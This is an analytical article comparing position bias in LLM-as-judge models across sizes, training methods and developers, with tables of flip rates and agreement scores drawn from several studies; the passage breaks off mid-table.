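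A judge can return a valid verdict every time and still choose mostly by position. Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model with 17 billion active parameters, never failed to give a verdict in the tests by Shi and colleagues. On DevBench it flipped on 88% of pairs, almost always towards the second answer, and it repeated its verdicts 98% of the time. On MT-Bench it flipped on only 21% of pairs and barely favoured either position. The model had the same tuning on both benchmarks, so a general weakness in its tuning can't explain the difference.

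Recent commercial models can also default to one position. *BayesJudge* counted how often three judges contradicted themselves on SummEval's summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had 908 order-affected results. It picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such results, split 68 to 38, with no clear direction in the other 36. A strong default is therefore poor evidence that a model is badly tuned. The default can also depend on the label, as it did for Claude-v1, which favoured the name "Assistant A".

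### A 70B model against a 405B model

Llama 3.3 70B has about a sixth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but Meta released it later, with newer tuning. The 70B model was the more consistent judge on both of Shi and colleagues' benchmarks.

| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | DevBench consistency | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 ± 0.16 | 0.89 ± 0.12 | 0% and 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.77 ± 0.16 | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 2% and 0% |

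The ranges overlap heavily, but this doesn't mean the models are equally consistent. The ± figures appear to show how much consistency varies between candidates and tasks, whereas a ranking depends on how precisely the average is known. If flips on the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the 3-point gap on MT-Bench has a margin of error of almost 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

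The 10-point gap on DevBench is less likely to be due to chance. DevBench's 14 tasks are criteria for judging three kinds of software design document, with eight questions per task, so there may be as few as 24 distinct questions. With the same correlation, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the smaller model was probably more consistent on DevBench. The MT-Bench results don't support a firm ranking.

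This comparison shows that a later model can make up for a large difference in size, but it can't isolate the effect of tuning because size and release changed together. Shi and colleagues didn't test Llama 3.1 70B, which would have separated the two. Comparing it with Llama 3.3 70B would show the effect of the newer release at a fixed size, and comparing it with Llama 3.1 405B would show the effect of size within one release. They also warn that their few Llama models may not support broader conclusions.

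Specialised training may have a similar effect in the Qwen2.5 family. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which Alibaba trained further on code, matched Qwen2.5-72B's consistency of 0.81 on DevBench's software tasks. On the more general MT-Bench, it scored 0.74 and the 72B model scored 0.77. Without a general 32B model for comparison, it is unclear how much the extra code training contributed.

### More training data shrinks the gap between sizes

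The most informative test of tuning and size together is *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023), which trained Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4's evaluations. Each training example contained a question, two answers, GPT-4's scores for them and its reasons. The trained judge scores both answers. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores count as a tie.

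The researchers varied the number of training examples from 3,500 to 100,000 and tested every judge on a validation set of 5,000 examples. The table gives flip rates, converted from consistency, for judges without special protection against position bias.

| Training examples | 7B | 13B | 33B | Gap between 7B and 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 26.6% | 21.1% | 14.8% | 11.7 points |
| 10,000 | 21.8% | 18.1% | 13.6% | 8.2 points |
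| 30,000 | 19.1% | 17.0% | 12.7% | 6.5 points |
| 100,000 | 17.4% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 5.3 points |

Larger judges flipped less often at every amount of training data, but training on more data cut the gap between the smallest and largest by more than half. At 100,000 examples, the difference between 7B and 13B was within sampling error. The 7B judge trained on 100,000 examples flipped less often than the 13B judge trained on 3,500. Comparing only the lightly trained judges would greatly overestimate how much size matters after thorough training.

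Accuracy, measured as agreement with GPT-4, also rose from 75.9% to 83.7% for the 7B judge and from 85.4% to 90.1% for the 33B judge.

Larger models and more training data both helped mainly by reducing flips towards the first answer. These fell from 19.8% of pairs for the lightly trained 7B judge to 6.9% for the fully trained 33B judge. Flips towards the second answer stayed between 4.5% and 6.7% in all 12 combinations of size and data. Some of these remaining flips may come from near ties.

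Another experiment in *JudgeLM* changed the tuning while holding model size and the number of examples fixed. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7B judges on 3,500 examples, one with a reference answer in each prompt and one without, and tested both on prompts with reference answers. The judge trained with references flipped on 18.8% of pairs, and the judge trained without them flipped on 32.3%. The second judge's flips favoured the first answer on 29.4% of pairs and the second answer on 2.8%. Unfamiliarity with the prompt format thus raised the flip rate by 13.5 points, more than the difference between 7B and 33B judges trained on the same amount of data.

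### The missing comparison of base and tuned models

A direct test of instruction tuning would give the same pairs, in both orders, to a base model and to the instruction-tuned model made from it. No published study seems to have done this. The claim that weak instruction tuning causes position bias therefore rests on indirect evidence, such as the effect of judge training in *JudgeLM*.

Judge training differs from general instruction tuning. Vicuna-13B's developers had already tuned it on conversations, but it still failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of the validation questions, according to Zhu and colleagues, while the trained judges never failed. A before-and-after comparison of flip rates would therefore have covered less than a quarter of the questions for the original model.

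A better test would use the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible verdicts, as Lee and colleagues did with PaLM 2. A base model assigns these probabilities even if it would never write a verdict in the required format. Testing the model after each stage of tuning would show whether position bias falls at the stage that teaches it to follow requests.

In their work on the causal mask, Wang and colleagues found less position bias in larger models. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer, their altered attention improved accuracy for every model except Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat. They suspect that this model was poorly trained, because Qwen-1.5-32B-Chat, which is less than half the size, did just as well with ordinary attention. But the tie could also mean that the benefit of size levels off, so their explanation is weak without a test that separates the effect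 of training from the effect of size.

### Training on both orders

Zhu and colleagues also tried to remove position bias through training. Their *swap augmentation* adds copies of training examples with the order of both the answers and GPT-4's scores reversed. The correct winner stays the same, so the judge can't reduce its errors by learning to favour a position.

This method was tested on its own only for the 7B judge trained on 3,500 examples. The judge's flip rate fell from 26.6% to 21.1%, and its agreement with GPT-4 rose from 75.9% to 76.5%. By comparison, almost tripling the training data to 10,000 examples lowered the flip rate to 21.8% and raised agreement to 78.9%.

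For all three sizes, the table compares plain judges trained on 100,000 examples with judges that combine swap augmentation and two methods for handling reference answers. All of them judged without reference answers.

| Size | Flip rate, plain | Flip rate, all methods | Agreement, plain | Agreement, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 17.4% | 16.4% | 83.7% | 81.1% |
| 13B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 85.9% | 84.3% |
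| 33B | 12.1% | 8.6% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

The methods helped the largest judge most, so the gap between the 7B and 33B judges widened again, from 5.3 to 7.8 points. The 33B judge flipped less often than its teacher, GPT-4, which flipped on 14.2% of pairs.

*JudgeLM* is now mainly of historical interest because its models and labels date from 2023. Later researchers moved from imitating a teacher's verdicts to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own reasoning and is rewarded for the result. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained two Llama models this way, at 8B and 70B. Its 22,000 training pairs were built so that one answer is worse, either because it gets a maths question wrong or, for other requests, because it responds to a distorted version of the request. The labels don't reproduce the position bias of a teacher, because they don't come from a teacher comparing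 the answers.

Each training batch contains both orders of a pair. Whitehouse and colleagues describe one reward for a correct verdict and a stricter one that the judge earns only if it is correct in both orders. The stricter reward differs from a reward for agreement between the two orders, as the average rewards for three invented judges show.

| Judge's rule | Reward for a correct verdict | Reward for agreement | Reward for being correct in both orders |
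|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Picks the longer answer, which is better on 60% of pairs | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

If a judge were rewarded only for giving the same verdict in both answer orders, always picking the longer answer would earn a perfect score. The stricter reward, which also requires the verdict to be correct, gives no credit for consistent mistakes, but it carries no information about why one answer is better. If longer answers usually win in the training data, the judge can still learn to prefer them.

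Whitehouse and colleagues report the share of pairs a judge gets right in both orders on two benchmarks. JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. FollowBenchEval has 205 pairs that test whether an answer meets a list of constraints. Random guessing would score about 25%, and always picking one position would score zero. EvalPlanner is an earlier judge trained on the same pairs with a different method.

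| Judge | Size | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, no judge training | 8B | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| EvalPlanner | 8B | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| J1 | 8B | 42.0% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.3, no judge training | 70B | 48.6% | 52.2% |
| EvalPlanner | 70B | 56.6% | 65.4% |
| J1 | 70B | 60.0% | 69.3% |

J1 training added 10 to 18 points at both sizes, so the large judge kept its lead of about 20 points. The trained 8B judge still scored below the untrained 70B model, although both differences are within the margin of error for tests this small. Part of the 70B model's lead may also come from its newer Llama release. A judge can improve its score by flipping less or by making fewer stable mistakes, and these scores combine the two.

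The training method mattered too. At 8B, EvalPlanner and J1 used the same starting model and the same pairs, but J1 scored 12 points higher on JudgeBench. Compared with the model without judge training, EvalPlanner gained 15 points on FollowBenchEval but did no better on JudgeBench. The ICLR version of *J1* (Whitehouse et al.) adds a 32B judge built from a Qwen model. This judge outperformed OpenAI's o3 and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on three of five benchmarks.

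Other small judges remain sensitive to order after reinforcement learning. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several with the answers in their original order, reversed, or in random order. RRM-7B's accuracy on a set of instruction-following pairs was 75.8% in one arrangement and 29.6% in another, so at least 46% of its verdicts must have changed. Two 7B versions of another judge, RM-R1, built on differently tuned models, varied by 11.9 and 9.9 points on the InfoBench benchmark. The paper's own judge, Rubric-ARM, stayed stable across arrangements, which the researchers link to randomising the answer order during training.

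### Consistent but wrong verdicts

Training for consistency could simply turn flips into mistakes that the judge repeats in both orders. Accuracy and flip rate together give a rough test of this. Let $a$ be a judge's accuracy averaged over both orders and $f$ its flip rate. Without ties, every flipped pair has one correct verdict and one wrong one, so

$$\text{correct in both orders}=a-\frac{f}{2},\qquad \text{wrong in both orders}=1-a-\frac{f}{2}.$$

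The table applies this to *JudgeLM*, using GPT-4's verdict in place of the correct one. This assumes that ties are rare and that the judge agrees with GPT-4 equally often in both answer orders.

| Judge | Matches GPT-4 in both orders | Flips | Differs from GPT-4 in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 3,500 examples, plain | 62.6% | 26.6% | 10.9% |
| 7B, 3,500 examples, swap augmentation | 66.0% | 21.1% | 12.9% |
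| 7B, 100,000 examples, plain | 75.0% | 17.4% | 7.6% |
| 7B, 100,000 examples, all methods | 72.9% | 16.4% | 10.7% |
| 33B, 100,000 examples, plain | 84.0% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| 33B, 100,000 examples, all methods | 84.7% | 8.6% | 6.7% |

Swap augmentation alone reduced flips by 5.4 points. About 3.4 of these points became stable agreement with GPT-4 and 2.1 became stable disagreement. With all three methods and 100,000 examples, the 33B judge's flips fell by 3.4 points, but most of that became stable disagreement. For the 7B judge, stable agreement fell. The two methods for reference answers may have caused some of this, because they changed the tasks the judges were trained on.

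A judge can disagree with GPT-4 without being wrong. GPT-4's verdict depends on the order of the answers for 14.2% of the pairs, and a judge without position bias would match an arbitrary label on those pairs only about half the time. It would disagree with GPT-4 on roughly 7% of all pairs even if it made no errors, which is about the figure for the 33B judge. Zhu and colleagues checked and corrected the validation labels by hand but don't report how many pairs this changed.

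Human labels support the more favorable interpretation. On the test set of PandaLM, an earlier trained judge, JudgeLM's agreement with human labels rose with size, from 65.1% at 7B to 69.0% at 13B and 75.2% at 33B. GPT-4's agreement was 66.5%.

Auto-J, a 13B judge from another group, shows more clearly that a judge can be consistent and still disagree with GPT-4. On the *JudgeLM* validation set, it was consistent on 84.3% of pairs, slightly more than the 7B JudgeLM with all methods, but it agreed with GPT-4 on only 74.9%, compared with 81.1% for JudgeLM. So at least 9.5% of its verdicts were consistent but different from GPT-4's.

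*OffsetBias* (2024) tested Auto-J on LLMBar, which includes adversarial pairs where the worse answer looks better on the surface. On those pairs, Auto-J's average accuracy was 27.4% and GPT-4o's was 79.0%. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs with human labels, Auto-J scored 73.6% and GPT-4o scored 80.8%. If the better answer came first in half of the adversarial pairs, a judge that always picked the same position would get about half of them right. Auto-J scored well below that, so unless it declared many ties, it must often have preferred the worse answer in both orders.

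## Comparing judges from different developers

Choosing a judge usually means comparing models from several developers, many of whom keep their parameter counts private. In the largest such comparison, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. The judges all worked on the same benchmarks, so their flip rates are comparable. The evidence about size is weaker, because the judges also differ in developer, age and tuning.

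### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues count nine providers, although their list names ten developers. The benchmarks were MT-Bench, with 2,391 pairs labelled by human experts; JudgeBench, with 350 hard pairs; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs. To measure flip rates, they had 17 of the judges compare the MT-Bench and JudgeBench pairs in both orders, with three to five runs each. To measure net position preference, they had all 21 judges compare the MT-Bench pairs in both orders.

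The researchers set the temperature to zero and turned off built-in reasoning where they could. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro could still use up to 128 tokens for reasoning, and the researchers listed no restriction on it for MiniMax-M2.7 or GPT-oss 120B. The results therefore mostly describe judges running without built-in reasoning.

Agreement with the labels is given as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

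$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts that match the labels, and $p_e$ is the share that would match if the judge picked each option just as often but independently of the labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. With two equally common labels, 83% agreement gives a kappa of 0.66.

The correction matters when the order of the answers is fixed. RewardBench's standard loader puts the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that picks the first answer 95% of the time would score 95%, whether or not it was choosing by position. Both $p_o$ and $p_e$ would then be 0.95, so kappa would be zero. Norman and colleagues randomised the order to avoid this.

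The table gives the results by developer, with prices in dollars per million input tokens. A dash means the study has no flip rate for that judge. GLM-5 comes from Zhipu, Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot and Mixtral from Mistral.

| Judge | Price | Net preference, MT-Bench | Flips, MT-Bench | Flips, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.875 |
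| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.00 | 0.015 | 4.1% | 8.5% | 0.782 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.00 | 0.008 | 7.4% | 14.6% | 0.633 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 0.653 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.00 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.25 | 0.002 | – | – | 0.603 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.578 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.50 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.75 | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% | 0.372 |
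| GPT-4.1 | 2.00 | 0.053 | 7.8% | 18.1% | 0.487 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.40 | 0.050 | – | – | 0.466 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 0.045 | – | – | 0.309 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.15 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.325 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.15 | 0.037 | 5.2% | 11.5% | 0.687 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 0.545 |
| GLM-5 | 1.00 | 0.052 | 9.6% | 22.7% | 0.596 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.60 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% | 0.720 |
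| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.283 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.715 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.20 | 0.058 | – | – | 0.271 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.20 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.289 |

### Net preference and the problem of ties

Some of the net preferences fit the idea that larger judges are less biased. Qwen3-8B, the smallest judge with a published size, has the highest, 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.125, while the higher-tier Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.002. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.015, and Claude Opus 4.6, one tier up, scores 0.004.

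OpenAI's models don't follow this pattern. GPT-5.4 scores 0.083, more than six times GPT-5.4-mini's 0.013. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are almost equal, at 0.045 and 0.047, although GPT-4o costs about 17 times as much. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini are also almost equal, at 0.053 and 0.050.

Ties probably distort all of these figures. If a judge can't declare a tie, its net preference can't exceed half its flip rate. The published values exceed this limit for nine of the 17 judges with a flip rate. Leaving ties in the denominator lowers the neutral value of P(first) by half the share of ties, so that share must be at least twice the amount by which a judge exceeds the limit.

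| Judge | Net preference | Half the flip rate | Minimum share of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.192 | 0.095 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.061 | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 0.044 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.057 | 5% |

The two measures come from separate runs, which could explain small discrepancies but not Qwen3-8B's, because that model gave nearly the same verdicts every time. Norman and colleagues don't state how they treat ties, but leaving ties in the denominator would explain the numbers.

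This makes the reversal between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini weak evidence. An unbiased judge that declares a tie in 17% of its verdicts would also score 0.083, so GPT-5.4 may just declare more ties. GPT-5.4-mini could prefer the first answer and still score low if its ties offset that preference. The same doubt applies to the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

Flip rates don't have this problem, and GPT-5.4 does better on them in both benchmarks. A small net preference can be misleading even without ties. MiniMax-M2.7 has a net preference of only 0.020 but flips on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs, almost as often as Qwen3-8B.

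### Larger gaps on hard pairs

Norman and colleagues report that the median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B went from 7.7% to 25.3%, and GPT-4o-mini from 12.7% to 38.0%. According to the appendix, 13 of the 17 judges flipped more often on JudgeBench, 10 of them at least 1.5 times as often. The main text gives a lower count, 7 of 16.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on about 2% of JudgeBench pairs, less often than on MT-Bench. That is only seven or eight pairs out of 350, so the drop could be due to chance. Still, neither model got worse on JudgeBench, where most others did.

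Order probably matters little on JudgeBench to a judge that can find the error in the worse answer, because the benchmark has hard pairs but no near ties. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the highest kappas on JudgeBench, while GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.3 70B are near the bottom. Across the 17 judges, kappa and flip rate correlate at −0.89 on JudgeBench and −0.74 on MT-Bench. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a judge that flips on a pair with one correct answer must be wrong in at least one of the two orders.

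Differences between tiers also grow on hard pairs. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are only 0.3 points apart on MT-Bench but 6.3 points apart on JudgeBench. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini grows from 2.3 to 9.1 points. Both JudgeBench gaps are more than three standard errors, so they are probably not due to chance. A buyer who tested these models only on MT-Bench would see little reason to pay for the higher tier.

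A lower flip rate doesn't always mean a more accurate judge. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 13 percentage points fewer JudgeBench pairs than GPT-4o-mini, but its raw agreement with the labels was slightly lower, at 66.4% against 67.6%. If ties were rare and accuracy was about the same in both orders, Llama was wrong in both orders on about 21% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini on about 13%, which means consistent mistakes replaced many of the flips that Llama avoided.

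The judges' agreement scores are also close together on MT-Bench, where kappa ranges from 0.376 to 0.511, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues attribute the 34-to-41-point gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench to agreement by chance, but chance can't explain all of it. Opus 4.6 has a raw agreement of 84.8%, which would give a kappa of 0.77 if the three labels were equally common. The published kappa is 0.489, which would require a chance agreement of 70%. More likely, raw agreement leaves out pairs that people labelled as ties, while kappa includes them. The kappas would then be low partly because judges pick a winner where people saw a tie.

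### Repeatable verdicts that depend on order

Norman and colleagues also measured how consistent each judge's verdicts were across repeated runs, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two sets of verdicts. A score of 1 means the judge gave the same verdict every time. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest scores on MT-Bench, 0.992 and 0.988, but also the largest net preferences.

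The paper calls this combination of consistency across reruns and position bias the "consistency-bias paradox". The two can occur together because rerunning a prompt leaves the answers in the same order. A judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict on every rerun, but would change its preferred answer on every pair when the order was swapped.

Ties may have inflated the net preferences, but the flip rates support the same conclusion. On MT-Bench, a single run of Qwen3-8B matched its majority verdict 99.5% of the time. Two runs therefore disagreed on about 1% of pairs, while swapping the answers changed the verdict on 18.9%. On JudgeBench, the figures were about 3% and 36.7%. Nearly all of Qwen3-8B's flips must have come from swapping the answers.

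High repeatability isn't a sign of position bias. On JudgeBench, Qwen3-8B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 all had a repeatability alpha between 0.974 and 0.979, but Qwen3-8B changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs when the two answers swapped places, while the other two did so on about 2%.

The same subtraction is unreliable for less repeatable judges. For Sonnet 4.6 on MT-Bench, it gives a repeat disagreement of about 5.6%, which is higher than the flip rate of 4.1%. If the verdicts came from single independent runs, the flip rate shouldn't be lower than the repeat disagreement on average. The published flip rates may compare verdicts pooled over several runs, which would remove some of the randomness. It is therefore unclear how much of GPT-5.4-mini's higher flip rate comes from answer order, because it also repeated itself less reliably than GPT-5.4.

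### Judges released later in 2026

Lukassen and colleagues (October 2026) tested five newer LLM judges alongside GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They mainly study typed decision models, but they gave the LLM judges the same prompts. The swap test used 439 pairs from five public datasets made for preference training, with questions ranging from code to role play. They instructed the judges to give a short explanation and ignore the order of the answers, and did not offer a tie as an option.

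The table shows the share of verdicts that changed after a swap and on a plain repeat, with the excess in percentage points.

| Judge | Changed after swap | Changed on repeat | Excess (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4% | 37 (32 to 42) |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 5% | 21 (17 to 25) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 2% | 3 (1 to 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 4% | 3 (1 to 6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3% | 1 (−1 to 3) |
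| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 9% | 6 (2 to 10) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9% | 6 (2 to 9) |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that none of the 2026 judges has a position bias, because no interval lies entirely above their 5-point threshold. But four of the five judges show a statistically significant effect of order, and the intervals for Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B and Haiku 5.5 span the threshold, so the test can neither confirm nor rule out a bias of that size for these three. The evidence for a lack of bias is strongest for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

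The direction of the flips has changed more clearly. Moving an answer from first to second place lowered its share of wins by about 39 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and by about 22 with GPT-4o. Among the 2026 judges, the largest drop was about 7 points, for Qwen3.8-27B. Haiku 5.5 flipped towards the first answer about as often as towards the second, so its drop was close to zero.

Comparing Sonnet 5.5 with Haiku 5.5 resembles a test of size, since Haiku is Anthropic's lower tier. Haiku changed twice as many verdicts as Sonnet when the answers were swapped, but it also changed more than twice as many when the same order was repeated. Subtracting the changes on repeats leaves only about 3 of the 8 points between them, and the intervals overlap. Most of Sonnet's apparent advantage therefore comes from being more consistent when the same comparison is repeated.

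These judges also ran with different settings, which affects comparisons between them. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash can't run without hidden reasoning, so they ran with it at low effort, while the other three ran without it. GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also used their providers' default temperature instead of zero, which may have made their judgments less repeatable.

Clef and Perplexity Decider are typed decision models that developers made by training Qwen3.8-27B further. Clef's excess was 14 points (11 to 17) and Perplexity Decider's was 8 (5 to 10), compared with 6 for the original. The size of the base model can't explain these differences, since it is the same for all three, but Lukassen and colleagues can't tell whether the extra training, the different request format or the missing explanation is responsible.

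### Conflicting results for Claude Haiku 4.5

Norman and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net preference of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. But in *BayesJudge*, the same model, run at temperature zero, chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of 1,000 pairs of SummEval news summaries.

*BayesJudge* estimates a position term $\beta$ for each judge, much like the order term Cai and colleagues fitted. For two equally good answers, the odds that the first beats the second are $e^{2\beta}$, ignoring ties.

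| Judge | Estimated $\beta$ | First answer's share of wins if quality is equal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 1% |

Answer order affected GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 329 pairs, compared with 908 for Haiku. On 273 of those 329 pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the second answer in both orders. On MT-Bench, the two judges had almost identical flip rates, 12.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 12.3% for Haiku.

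Different metrics can't explain this. Norman and colleagues' treatment of ties could exaggerate a preference for the second answer but couldn't hide one, because ties and wins for the second answer both lower P(first). Haiku's flip rate on MT-Bench also means any net preference there is at most about 0.06, while on SummEval the pairs on which it chose the same position twice are enough to give a net preference of about 0.40.

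The prompt is a more plausible cause. *BayesJudge* asked for only a letter (A, B or C). The records that Norman and colleagues describe include written reasoning for each verdict, so Haiku probably explained its choices on MT-Bench. Feng and colleagues found that one Qwen3 model flipped much more often when it gave only a verdict, while a smaller one's flip rate hardly changed. A similar sensitivity in Haiku would explain why the same prompt affected it so much more than it affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

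The task may also contribute, because both summaries in a pair cover the same article and may be harder to tell apart than two chatbot answers. The Flan-T5 and Llama 2 models that Liusie and colleagues tested also mostly favoured the second summary on SummEval. But the similarity of the summaries can't fully explain the bias, because GPT-4o-mini gave consistent verdicts on about two thirds of the pairs that Haiku judged.

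Separating these explanations would require running Haiku 4.5 on both sets of pairs with both prompts. *BayesJudge* includes an MT-Bench experiment, but only with GPT-4o-mini and without a position estimate. The result for Haiku 5.5 doesn't separate them either, since it is a newer model and was prompted to give an explanation.

A good result on MT-Bench doesn't mean Haiku 4.5 will judge reliably in other uses. If it saw each pair of summaries only once, with the single-letter prompt, it would pick the second summary roughly 80% of the time or more. A swap test should use the same prompt and kind of answer as the planned evaluation.

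### Price and tier as substitutes for size

Norman and colleagues sort their judges into three tiers: widely used production models, cost-conscious models, and recent frontier and open models. The tiers don't correspond to model size, since the production tier contains both GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4 is in the cost-conscious tier, although it costs more than any production model. The average net preference is 0.070 for the production tier, 0.039 for the cost-conscious tier and 0.036 for the frontier tier, so the frontier tier has almost no advantage over the cost-conscious one.

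A developer's own labels, such as Opus and Sonnet or full and mini, are a better guide to size. They probably rank models of the same generation correctly, but they don't show how much the sizes differ. They are also unreliable across generations, since a new mini model could be larger or smaller than the previous one.

Price has similar problems. It depends on the cost of running a model, the seller's margin and competition, as well as size. For the open models, Norman and colleagues used the prices of Fireworks, a hosting company, which the developers don't set. Several pairs of judges with the same input price behave very differently:

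- Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 both cost $3.00, but the newer model flips a little over half as often on both benchmarks.
- GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss 120B both cost $0.15, but on JudgeBench their flip rates are 38.0% and 11.5%.

Across the 17 judges with flip rates, more expensive models still tend to flip less, with a rank correlation between price and flip rate of about −0.5 on MT-Bench and −0.6 on JudgeBench. These correlations don't separate the effect of size from that of newer training, because higher prices often reflect both.

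Three of these judges have their parameter counts in their names. On JudgeBench, the flip rate falls from 36.7% for Qwen3-8B to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and 11.5% for GPT-oss 120B. This drop may not be due to size alone, because the models come from three developers, and GPT-oss 120B is also the newest and may have used its built-in reasoning. GPT-oss 120B is the cheapest of the three despite being the largest, so ranking them by price would not rank them by size.

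### Flip rates from different years

The 2026 median of about 9% on MT-Bench can't show how position bias has changed since 2023, because the earlier results for GPT-4 come from different pairs of answers. Zheng and colleagues measured 35% for GPT-4 on near ties, which would suggest that bias has since fallen by 26 points, but starting from GPT-4's 1.2% on the GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B pairs would suggest that it has risen.

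The same model can have different flip rates in different studies. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on about 20% of MT-Bench pairs in the study by Shi and colleagues and on 7.7% in the study by Norman and colleagues. Both studies used MT-Bench questions, but the answers, temperatures and prompts differed.

Lukassen and colleagues gave old and new judges the same pairs and the same prompt, so their results are good evidence of progress. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model of moderate size, was much less sensitive to order than GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 flagship.

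Norman and colleagues found less even progress. On JudgeBench, GPT-5.4 flipped less often than GPT-4.1 (10.5% against 18.1%), and GPT-5.4-mini flipped about half as often as GPT-4o-mini. On MT-Bench, both newer models flipped slightly more often than the older ones. Of these model lines, only Claude Sonnet improved on both benchmarks.

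## Choosing between a larger judge, reasoning, and asking in both orders

If a cheap judge changes its verdict too often when the answers are swapped, its user can switch to a larger model, turn on reasoning, or ask about each pair in both orders. All three cost more per verdict, but none requires training a judge. Asking in both orders cancels a preference for one position but doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes in both orders. A larger model or reasoning may correct some of those mistakes.

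### Combining two verdicts

The conservative rule, which Zheng and colleagues used, treats a flip as a tie. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) applies it to essay marking, with a judge that picks the better of two essays or declares a tie. If one essay wins in both orders, it gets a full win. Otherwise, each essay gets half a win. The rule ignores a weak preference for one essay, such as a win in one order and a tie in the other.

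Averaging, which Lee and colleagues used to label training data, keeps that information. If a judge gives a bonus point to whichever answer comes first, the bonus cancels out because each answer gets it once. Averaging probabilities works similarly. Suppose answer X has a 0.9 chance of winning when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The two most likely verdicts contradict each other, so the conservative rule gives a tie, but the average is 0.65, so X wins under averaging.

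In the fitted model with an order term, the log-odds of a win for X are $d+b$ when X comes first and $d-b$ when it comes second. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two probabilities. Their average is above one half when $p_1 > 1-p_2$, which in log-odds means

$$d+b > b-d, \quad\text{or}\quad d>0.$$

Averaging therefore removes the offset $b$, however large, and leaves the sign of $d$, the judge's estimate of which answer is better. If that estimate is wrong, the averaged verdict is wrong too.

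In a hypothetical example, a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders, and each pair has one better answer. The judge picks the better answer both times on 60 pairs, the worse answer both times on 10, and whichever answer is shown first on the other 30.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, better answer always first | 90 | 10 | 0 |
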